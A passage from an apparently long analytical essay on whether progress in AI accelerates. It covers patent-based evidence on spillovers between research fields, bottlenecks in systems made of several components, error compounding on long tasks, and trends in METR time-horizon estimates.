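Forethought responds that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of A let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, r in this example would return to 1.33. That seems likely for some experiments, such as testing a small change to a model's training. It seems less likely for methods that only show their value in very large training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues found that such methods had driven much of past progress. If efficiency gains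 shrink when compute stops growing, historical estimates of r will also be too high for a world with fixed compute.

### The help already inside these estimates

Bloom and colleagues considered whether discoveries in other fields might distort their results. A new material, for instance, could improve chips without adding to the chip industry's research spending. They argued that such help would raise the measured productivity of chip research, so productivity fell 18-fold despite it. An estimate of research productivity for all of AI likewise includes any gains that progress on one subproblem brings to another.

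Help that economists don't measure can make ideas look harder to find if it grows more slowly than the research effort they do measure. Suppose chip progress depends equally on the industry's own research and on outside research, so that its growth rate is proportional to the square root of their product. If the industry's research rises 18-fold and outside research stays the same, the growth rate rises only 4.2-fold. Growth per chip researcher therefore falls 4.2-fold, even though ideas have not become harder to find in either kind of research.

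Fort and colleagues suggest that companies in the wider economy may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Companies' own patents predict about as much growth as before, but the part of growth that their patents don't explain has fallen. If they are right, the help that innovators get from one another's work can weaken over time, and forecasters shouldn't assume that it grows as a field accumulates knowledge. But changes in regulation or competition could produce the same pattern.

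An overall estimate of φ also can't separate the help subproblems give each other from each subproblem's effect on its own progress. If several subproblems progress together, a φ of 0.8 could mean that each has an own effect of 0.8 and gets no help from the others, or that each has an own effect of −1.2 and gets help worth 2. With constant effort, progress would follow t^5 in either case. But if work on all the other subproblems stopped, progress on the remaining one would still follow t^5 in the first case, while in the second it would slow to about t^0.45.

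These estimates can still limit how strong the help has been. If φ were 1 or more and extra researchers made any difference, growing effort should have raised the percentage growth rate. In chips, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed flat, so past discoveries of every kind, including those from other fields, didn't help enough to bring φ up to 1. The same reasoning would apply to AI if software efficiency had grown at a steady rate while effort expanded. However, the best-known estimate for language models assumes a steady rate in its main formula, so it is weak evidence that the rate was steady.

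To measure directly how much work on one subproblem speeds up the others, researchers would need separate records of effort and progress for each subproblem, and a period when effort on one changed without a similar change in the others. For example, if several laboratories suddenly moved staff into memory research while their planning teams stayed the same size, researchers could check whether those planning teams then progressed faster than similar teams elsewhere. They would also have to rule out common causes, such as a new supply of chips, that could speed up both kinds of research at once.

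## Do discoveries in one field speed up research in another?

Nobody seems to have made that comparison between AI laboratories, but economists have done something similar with patents. Patents cite earlier patents, and patent offices sort them into hundreds of technologies, so researchers can check whether a burst of invention in one technology leads to more invention in the technologies that cite it.

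### Turning citations into a network

Researchers build a network by counting how often each field cites each of the others. Suppose 60% of vision papers' citations to other AI subfields go to machine learning, 30% to language and 10% to robotics. Vision then draws its outside knowledge from those fields in the same proportions. The three fields are "upstream" of vision, and vision is "downstream" of them. If output grows by 10% in machine learning, 20% in language and not at all in robotics, vision's upstream knowledge grows by 12%.

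If discoveries in one field speed up research in another, a field should progress faster after knowledge grows quickly in the fields it builds on. But linked fields also share customers, funding and tools, so they could speed up together without helping each other. Most of the work in these studies goes into separating the two explanations.

Citations are an imperfect record of influence, partly because patent law and examination procedures affect them. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) instead uses the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts to measure how closely technologies depend on each other.

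### Upstream patents and later patents

In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) studied 1.8 million US patents. They measured how often patents in each field cited patents in other fields in 1975–1994, then used those citation rates and earlier patenting in the cited fields to predict patenting in 1995–2004. They accounted for delays by using separate rates for cited patents of different ages. For example, they predicted a 1990 patent's effect on another field in 1997 from how often that field had cited seven-year-old patents from the first field.

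Two of their fields, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Each drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from one upstream field. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the field upstream of coatings than in the one upstream of nuclear and X-ray technology. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

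Across 36 broad fields, upstream patents explained 55% of the variation in later patenting. Much of this is because large fields tend to stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each field's usual size and for changes affecting all fields in a given year, upstream patents explained 14%. When the patenting they predicted from upstream fields rose 10%, actual patenting rose about 8.5%. With 353 narrower classes, the figure was 3–4%.

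They tested for a common cause by checking whether patents in downstream fields were as good a predictor as patents in upstream ones, as they should be if a boom had increased patenting across a cluster of linked fields at once. The upstream fields mattered most. This is good evidence against a simultaneous boom, but a common cause could still reach upstream fields first. Growing demand for computers, for instance, might increase chip research before it increases research on the devices that use the chips.

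There are other reasons for some caution. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared only classes within the same broad category, the effect of a 10% rise in upstream patenting fell from about 3.5% to 1.9%. The results also depended on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data, and the study period includes the internet boom.

### Using tax changes to rule out a common cause

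*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) extends the test by using changes in US state taxes that affected research in some fields more than others. States tax research differently and change their rules at different times. If a state with many semiconductor laboratories introduces a tax credit, semiconductor research becomes cheaper relative to research concentrated in other states. Liu and Ma predicted each sector's patents from these tax changes alone, then checked whether the predicted patents upstream led to more patents downstream.

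The table shows their estimates of the percentage rise in a sector's patents when its upstream knowledge rises by 1%, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates all adjust for the sector's own research spending. The US data cover 95 sectors, and the international data cover up to 570 combinations of country and sector.

| Comparison | United States | International |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.16 (0.06) |
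| Also adjusting for downstream patents | 0.61 (0.19) | 0.19 (0.06) |
| Also adjusting for patents in supplier industries | 0.51 (0.17) | 0.16 (0.06) |
| Upstream patents predicted from tax changes | 0.58 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.11) |

The tax estimates are close to the basic ones, which suggests that common causes don't explain most of the link. Downstream patents had no clear effect in either dataset. The international comparison also adjusts for anything that affects one technology worldwide in a given year, such as a global boom in batteries. Its smaller effects may partly reflect barriers to sharing knowledge across borders.

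This is the strongest causal evidence of the three patent studies, though the US tax estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.1. The estimate could also be biased if linked sectors do their research in the same states. A tax credit would then help the downstream sector directly, and adjusting for that sector's own spending may not remove the whole effect.

Liu and Ma also found that the benefit of past upstream knowledge halves in about four years, and that knowledge flows mostly one way. Most sectors cite a few central ones, such as medical science, computing and semiconductors, which rarely cite the peripheral sectors in return. One-way help can't produce explosive growth in the equations for several subproblems.

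### How close is the help to the threshold?

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, fitted almost the same equations to patents. They used 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, sorted into about 650 technologies. In their model, the effect of technology j on research in technology i is

φᵢⱼ = β × Wᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the share of technology i's citations, including those to itself, that go to technology j. Each technology's shares add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects is β. If β were above 1, growth would explode at constant effort.

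Pichler and colleagues estimated a β of 0.85 from growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. With constant effort, each doubling would take 4–11% longer than the last. That is close to exponential growth, which requires a β of 1.

The true value may well be lower than the estimate, because the study had no direct measure of research effort. It compared each technology's growth with its neighbours' growth over the same period. If a boom brought more researchers to several linked technologies at once, the model could wrongly attribute the resulting growth to help between them.

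The main check was to scramble the citation network 1,000 times, so that each technology kept the same citation shares but the shares pointed to randomly chosen technologies. In the real network, technologies grew faster when their neighbours did. In the scrambled networks, the average correlation between a technology's growth and its neighbours' growth was close to zero. This shows that the correlation depends on which technologies are linked. The check can't rule out a common cause, because technologies that cite each other are also more likely to share one.

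Pichler and colleagues also fitted the model to data up to 2002 and used it to forecast patenting for 2003–2017. On average, its percentage errors were about 20 points smaller than those of standard forecasts based only on each technology's own past. When they gave the model the neighbours' actual future growth, the improvement was 28 points. The 20-point improvement is impressive because the model used no future information, but it doesn't prove that there were spillovers. The model partly averages each technology's past growth with that of similar technologies, which can improve a forecast just by reducing noise.

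Liu and Ma's US estimate gives another rough measure of the distance to the threshold. If every subproblem received a total cross effect of 0.56 from the others, its own effect would have to exceed 0.44 for growth to explode without more researchers. Past work in a field would therefore have to make later research in that field considerably easier, even after researchers had made the obvious discoveries. These exponents also describe numbers of patents. If successive patents add less to performance, progress in a technology can slow while its patent count keeps growing quickly.

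Patenting seems to have grown faster in groups of technologies that feed back into one another. *Technology networks* (2018) compares patent classes inside and outside an "autocatalytic set", a group in which patenting in each class tends to follow patenting in at least one other member. Average patenting rose inside the set and stayed roughly flat outside it, so the gap grew from 2-fold to 10-fold by 2011. But a common cause, such as a boom in computing, could also have raised patenting across the set.

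### Inventions have become less alike

The help researchers get from one another's work can also weaken. In *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that inventors have spread out across a wider range of ideas and now learn less from one another. The US Patent Office called a clash between applications for the same invention an "interference", as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents on the same day in 1876. Interferences fell from 2.7% of patents in 1864–1901 to 0.05% in 1998–2014.

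The researchers also used language models to compare the text of more than 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023. Average similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations by 1980. It reached its lowest point around 1999 and then partly recovered, largely because some companies filed many similar patents.

The measured trend in similarity depends heavily on the method. An older technique based on word counts shows similarity rising, partly because it treats "velocipede" and "bicycle" as unrelated. Ganguli and colleagues therefore tested several methods against known interferences, human judgements and patent classifications, and the word-count method did worst on all three. The independent record of falling interferences also supports their result.

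Their evidence that spillovers have declined is less direct. In their model, as the frontier of knowledge gets harder to reach, inventors move further apart technologically to avoid competition, which makes it harder to borrow each other's ideas. They estimate that this spreading out reduced annual US productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points in 1948 and 0.14 points in 2015. They report that these effects are similar in size to those implied by an earlier study of companies, though that study also used tax changes and a different measure of technological distance.

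By one estimate, spreading out accounts for about 40% of the decline in US research productivity, but most of that share doesn't come from weaker spillovers. Research productivity fell by 5.6% a year, of which 2.36 percentage points came from spreading out. Only 0.11 of those points come from slower productivity growth, the part that most directly reflects lost spillovers. The rest comes from higher research spending, as more inventors enter and each invests more.

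By contrast, Pichler and colleagues found that the correlation between linked technologies' growth rates has generally become stronger since the 1940s. Both results could be right, because individual inventors may learn less from their nearest neighbours while whole technologies become more dependent on one another, or on common causes such as computing.

Ganguli and colleagues found that patents within a technology class usually become less alike as the class ages. AI may be at an early stage of this process, with many teams working on nearly the same ideas. If AI research follows the same path, and if spillovers do weaken as work becomes less alike, each team's work would help other teams less as the field matures.

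### Citations between AI subfields

Studies of AI papers describe the links between subfields, but not how those links affect the speed of research. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, examined 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning from 2015 to 2024. They used software to find sentences that stated a limitation, suggested future work or made a similar claim, and to match those sentences to related papers. A third of the resulting 573,126 links connect a stated limitation to a paper that appears to address it. In a sample of 300 links of all types, the majority label from three human judges matched the software's label about 80% of the time.

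Links within each community were more common than they would be if researchers ignored the boundaries, and most links between communities were less common. Language and vision were the most separate pair. Ordinary citations showed the same pattern, so the matching software probably didn't create it.

The boundaries may be weakening. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that subfields came to rely less on their own work and more on outside disciplines. Neither study treats reinforcement learning or robotics as a separate field, so neither can show how much those fields draw on language or vision.

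Changes in research topics show a similar pattern. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the leading topics at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, were specific to vision until 2022. Language-related work then became prominent, with about 124 papers on models that combine vision and language and about 65 on large language models.

### How the transformer spread

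The transformer is the clearest case of a major tool passing from one AI subfield to another. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. By December 2020, vision researchers were using it to classify images, detect objects and understand video (*A Survey on Visual Transformer*, 2020). One model, ViT, cut an image into patches and processed them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *Transformers in Vision* (2021) credits the breakthroughs in language with prompting vision researchers to adapt the design.

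The transformer spread further over the next few years. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) lists uses in audio and in tasks that combine text with images. *Vision Transformers in Medical Computer Vision* (2022) counts more than 50 papers from 2021 that applied transformers to medical images. AlphaFold also used the design for protein folding.

This is a research spillover, because vision researchers could adapt a working design instead of inventing their own. We can't infer from it how much time they saved, because without that design, convolutional networks, the previous standard in vision, might have kept improving, or researchers might have found another good alternative. Paper counts can't settle this, since a popular method attracts papers even if it brings little extra progress.

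The transformer may also have caused a single jump in vision rather than lasting acceleration. Suppose vision scores rise by 10 points a year, gain an extra 15 points in the year the field adopts the transformer, and then return to rising by 10, so later research is no faster than before. Mutual reinforcement requires the yearly gain to stay higher or further spillovers to keep arriving. A shared design could make further spillovers more likely, because a training method that works for language can often be tried on images with few changes.

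### The study that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how progress in one AI subfield changes the later rate of progress in another. Researchers could adapt Liu and Ma's method to produce one. They would divide AI into several dozen tasks, because four broad subfields followed for ten years would give only 40 observations, compared with 1,900 in the basic US comparison. They would measure each task's progress by its compute-equivalent gain instead of its number of papers, and record how many researchers and how much experimental compute went into it.

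They would then fix the citation network using papers from before the study period and estimate

progress on task i = a × own effort + b × earlier progress upstream + task effect + year effect

The task effect allows for some tasks improving faster than others, and the year effect removes changes that help every task equally, such as cheaper chips. The coefficient b measures the spillover. If b is positive, earlier progress on downstream tasks should have a much weaker effect, as it did for patents.

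The study would also need an outside event that changed effort in only some subfields, such as new government funding for robotics alone.

Researchers could test this more easily with the transformer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that vision transformers match or exceed convolutional networks when they have enough training data. If the transformer sped up vision research, progress after 2020 should have sped up more on tasks with large datasets than on tasks with small ones. Tasks with large datasets may also benefit more from growing compute, so researchers would have to compare models trained with the same amount of compute. They would also need several years of results after the switch to transformers to tell a lasting increase in speed from a single jump.

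## What happens when one subproblem lags behind?

Even if advances on one subproblem speed up research on the others, the argument still requires premise 4, that no lagging subproblem holds the whole system back enough to cancel the gain. Whether this is true depends on how hard the lagging part is to improve and how the system's components combine.

### The same progress, different totals

Suppose memory, binding and planning each start at level 1 and gain one level a year, with no research spillover between them. If capability is the product of the three levels, it grows cubically: 1, 8, 27, 64. If capability equals the lowest level, it grows linearly: 1, 2, 3, 4. Each component improves at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the components combine.

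If memory never improves, the product still grows, now as t², but the lowest level stays at 1 forever.

Economists describe the range between these cases with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, which measures how easily strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. A standard formula for three components is

capability = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ)/3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If all three components are at level 10, capability is 10 whatever σ is, so σ matters only when the components are uneven. (The t³ growth above comes instead from using the product, which is the cube of the geometric mean.) In the table, planning and binding have reached level 10.

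| σ | Rule | Capability with memory at 1 | Capability with memory at 2 | Gain from raising memory from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | average | 7.0 | 7.3 | 1.4× |
| 2 | – | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.7× |
| 1 | geometric mean | 4.6 | 5.8 | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | harmonic mean | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4× |
| 0 | weakest component | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10× |

When σ is low, poor memory prevents most of the progress on planning and binding from raising capability until memory improves. When σ is below 1, a fixed level of memory also limits how high capability can go. For example, if σ is 0.5 and memory stays at 1, capability cannot exceed 3, however good planning and binding become.

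### Long tasks and small errors

Long tasks are a case where we can work out σ. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the length it completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent and any error ends the task, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 693. The number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

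*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain how models can seem to level off on short tests while the tasks they can complete keep getting longer. As reliability on each step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, task length doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each doubling takes a smaller improvement in reliability than the one before.

Now suppose every step requires correct recall, binding and planning. Recall fails 1% of the time and the other two fail 0.1% of the time each, so the agent manages 58 steps. Perfect binding and planning would raise this only to 69, whereas cutting recall failures to 0.1% would raise it to 231. If we measure each component by the length of task it would allow if the others were perfect, the lengths combine like this:

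1/H = 1/H₁ + 1/H₂ + 1/H₃

This is the harmonic mean apart from a factor of three, so σ is 0.5, which means that components substitute poorly for one another in long tasks of this kind.

Small gains in reliability can therefore produce large gains in task length, but they don't necessarily make progress accelerate on a logarithmic scale. If the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, the logarithm of task length rises in a straight line. The line curves upwards only if the error rate falls by a larger percentage each year.

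### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions only for illustration, then tested how models behave. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the facts and the plan, the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

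Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, it wouldn't have reached that point until turn 69.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record but were still prone to repeat earlier mistakes, so the formula is too optimistic for models like these.

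Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply about one error in 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Unlike a chain of steps that each depend on the last, a sum can also be split into parts.

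Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. This supports Herd's point that checking one's work is valuable. The gains from correction and reliability also multiply, since halving both the error rate and the share of errors an agent misses makes the task it can complete four times as long. However, the ability to check doesn't come automatically with the other skills. When Sinha and colleagues told models without this reasoning training to verify their answers, the models still made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones.

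### Designs with many dependent parts

A lagging component can also be hard to improve because many other components depend on it. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and its dependents, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

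If each change affects d components, including the one the inventor picked, the total cost eventually falls as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and components are independent (d = 1), the total number of attempts must double to halve the cost. If each change affects three components, the total must increase eightfold, because a change that improves one component will often make another worse. The total number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate.

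To put the result in terms of the earlier growth equation, we can treat the level of technology as 1 divided by cost and assume a steady rate of attempts. Then φ = 1 − γd, which is 0 for independent components and −2 when each change affects three components. In this model, more interaction between components slows progress, as Herd's critic suggested.

When some components have more connections than others, the slowest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. Progress is fairly steady if several components are equally slow, but if a single one is slowest, the technology goes through long periods of little change, broken by occasional large improvements.

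McNerney and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations, and their formula fits a common pattern in industry, where costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The model assumes that components are chosen at random, but real researchers can concentrate on the slowest one or redesign the system so that fewer parts depend on it. The model also leaves out research spillover, because a successful change in the model never makes the next one easier to find.

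### Unbalanced progress in the economy

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked for the same problem in 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. They argue that a car maker, for example, can't get the full benefit of better sensors and software if batteries don't improve too. They compared industries whose suppliers had improved evenly with industries whose suppliers had not, measuring productivity as output relative to all inputs. When the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was twice as large, an industry's own productivity growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower.

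This variance increased over the period. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

They found a similar pattern in patents. Sectors that drew on technologies with uneven rates of patenting produced fewer patents themselves. A lagging field may therefore weaken research spillovers as well as the finished product, which would make premise 2 depend partly on premise 4.

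The evidence is disputed, though. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the productivity data behind the main result look very different from other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, unbalanced progress was "if anything, good for growth". They call the harm from imbalance an intriguing but unproven conjecture, which seems fair.

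If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, fixing a bottleneck should bring a burst of growth. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes them predicting a "rapid takeoff" in productivity once lagging industries catch up, a prediction they call "perhaps even rash". Their history of batteries shows that the burst can take a long time. Lithium-ion batteries eventually made fully electric cars practical, along with drones and other products few people had foreseen. But in 1997, 24 years after the lithium-ion battery was invented, the first Toyota Prius still used an older kind of battery to assist a petrol engine.

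Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call tasks **weak links** when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and the tasks that people still do hold back total output.

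If a project has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the time, and machines finish any automated task instantly, then automating five tasks makes the project twice as fast, automating nine makes it ten times as fast, and automating the tenth removes the limit on its speed. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

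Weak links delay explosive growth but don't necessarily prevent it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with the research network of Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### The uneven abilities of AI models

In AI, the clearest example of a lagging ability has been long-term memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores two OpenAI models on each. The table gives the scores as percentages of the human standard.

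| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

Scores on five abilities rose by at least 40 points, while memory storage stayed at zero and two others did not change. If progress on some abilities reliably improved the rest, we'd expect every score to rise at least a little. The comparison covers only two models and the scoring is coarse, but the pattern fits better with separate subproblems that need separate solutions.

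The average treats the abilities as perfect substitutes. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the scores with the formula for σ given earlier. GPT-5 scored 58% with the ordinary average (one point above the original paper's figure), 16% with the geometric mean and nearly zero with the harmonic mean. Averaging over this range of rules gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

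Fourati then simulated a model whose memory storage score had risen from 0% to 30% and found a substantial improvement. With the same scores, the ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

We shouldn't take the size of this leap literally. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of one in ten thousand, GPT-5 would have scored about 25% instead of 16%. The right σ also depends on the task. A model with no long-term memory can still solve a mathematics problem, but will struggle with a job that requires learning from colleagues over several months.

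Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Laura Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). They also noted that on a visual reasoning test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of each puzzle than when they saw the picture, which suggests that weak vision was limiting their reasoning.

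The exception was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Khoja and Hiscott thought this would require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models but smaller than the transformer. A long context window can imitate long-term memory for a while, but they considered it impractical over weeks or months. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

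These assessments date from October 2025, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. The 2026 experiments described earlier show that a memory of stored notes can help agents, but such memory is only part of continual learning. Yuan and colleagues' household agent, for instance, could not revise its lessons once the test began.

### Tasks that are hard to check

By late 2026, some researchers were more concerned about a different gap, between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at easily verified tasks. But when they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

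METR reported a similar weakness in November 2026, alongside continued exponential progress on checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

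This is good evidence for a gap but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require repeated tests of both kinds of task on comparable scales, and Kapoor and colleagues describe their results as the first of a planned series. A growing gap also wouldn't mean that open-ended skills had stopped improving. If scores rose from 20% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended tasks, the gap would widen from 10 points to 50.

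Still, a persistent gap would weaken the mutual-reinforcement argument. Research includes choosing questions and judging results, and great skill at programming may not make up for doing these badly.

### A brake or a sudden release

These two readings are compatible, because when elasticity is low, a lagging component strongly limits overall capability and fixing it is valuable. The readings differ mostly on how long the fix will take and how much improvement the next weakest component will allow. If GPT-5's overall ability had equalled its lowest score, perfect memory storage would have raised it only from 0% to 30%, where speed would have become the limit.

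People may not know what the next limit is until they reach it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was new, gives the example of self-driving cars. Designers can't learn much about windblown rubbish until the car can stay in its lane, and the car won't drive far enough to meet many fire crews until it can cope with rubbish. The post expected human-level AI to be decades away, which looks less convincing after the progress since then. But it also doubted that language models would acquire long-term memory just by getting larger, which fits GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory.

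Fixing a lagging component can make capability jump without causing lasting acceleration. Suppose capability equals the level of the weakest component, and memory stays at level 1 for nine years while planning and binding climb to level 10. If researchers then improve memory so much that it no longer limits the system, capability jumps from 1 to 10 in a single year. After that, it gains one level a year, the rate at which planning and binding improve, because the jump came from earlier progress on those two components. Growth would keep accelerating only if later fixes produced larger and larger jumps, or if the improved system sped up research.

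Companies can also respond to a bottleneck by moving people to it. Suppose 30 researchers work in equal groups on planning, binding and memory, and the first two gain one level a year while memory gains only 0.2. Moving about 11 researchers to memory, for a total of about 21 there, would let all three components gain 0.43 levels a year, more than doubling the pace of the whole system. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 0.5), the best they can do is 0.33 levels a year, with 28 of the 30 working on memory. In both cases the system improves less than half as fast as it would if memory were as easy as the rest. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that the leading companies were already putting substantial resources into memory.

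## Has AI progress accelerated, and is mutual reinforcement the reason?

Spillovers between subproblems speed up overall progress, and lagging subproblems slow it down. Nobody has measured the two effects separately in AI, but the overall trend includes both. If mutual reinforcement already outweighs the drag from lagging subproblems, progress should have curved upwards on a scale where it used to be linear, and growth in compute and research effort shouldn't fully explain the change.

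### Time horizons

METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of 10 each year. On a logarithmic chart, the newer line is 1.9 times as steep.

The change came in stages. The first three rows of the table use August 2025 estimates from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

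| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend up to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10× |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already estimated 10-fold growth a year, so the pace seems to have changed little since then. It looks more like the growth rate rose and then held steady than like it is still rising, although the two estimates probably share a lot of data.

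The tests also changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the older set was nearly used up by March. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November the best public models reached about 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. An increase from 12 to 27 hours in eight months would match the old pace of doubling every seven months, but the two figures come from different tasks and the first is very uncertain.

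The growth trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong writer called ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias remains untested. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

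### A steeper line or a curve

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so this is a better test than checking which curve passes closest to all the points.

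Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best forecasts for them came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its rules give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

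Whether AI progress sped up once or keeps speeding up matters for the mutual-reinforcement argument. If a capability index gains 10 points a year for two years and then 20 a year for the next three, one new training method could explain the change. If it instead gains 10, 12, 15, 19 and 24 points over those five years, something is compounding. Epoch AI's best fit has a single speed-up, but several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

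### Anthropic and Google DeepMind
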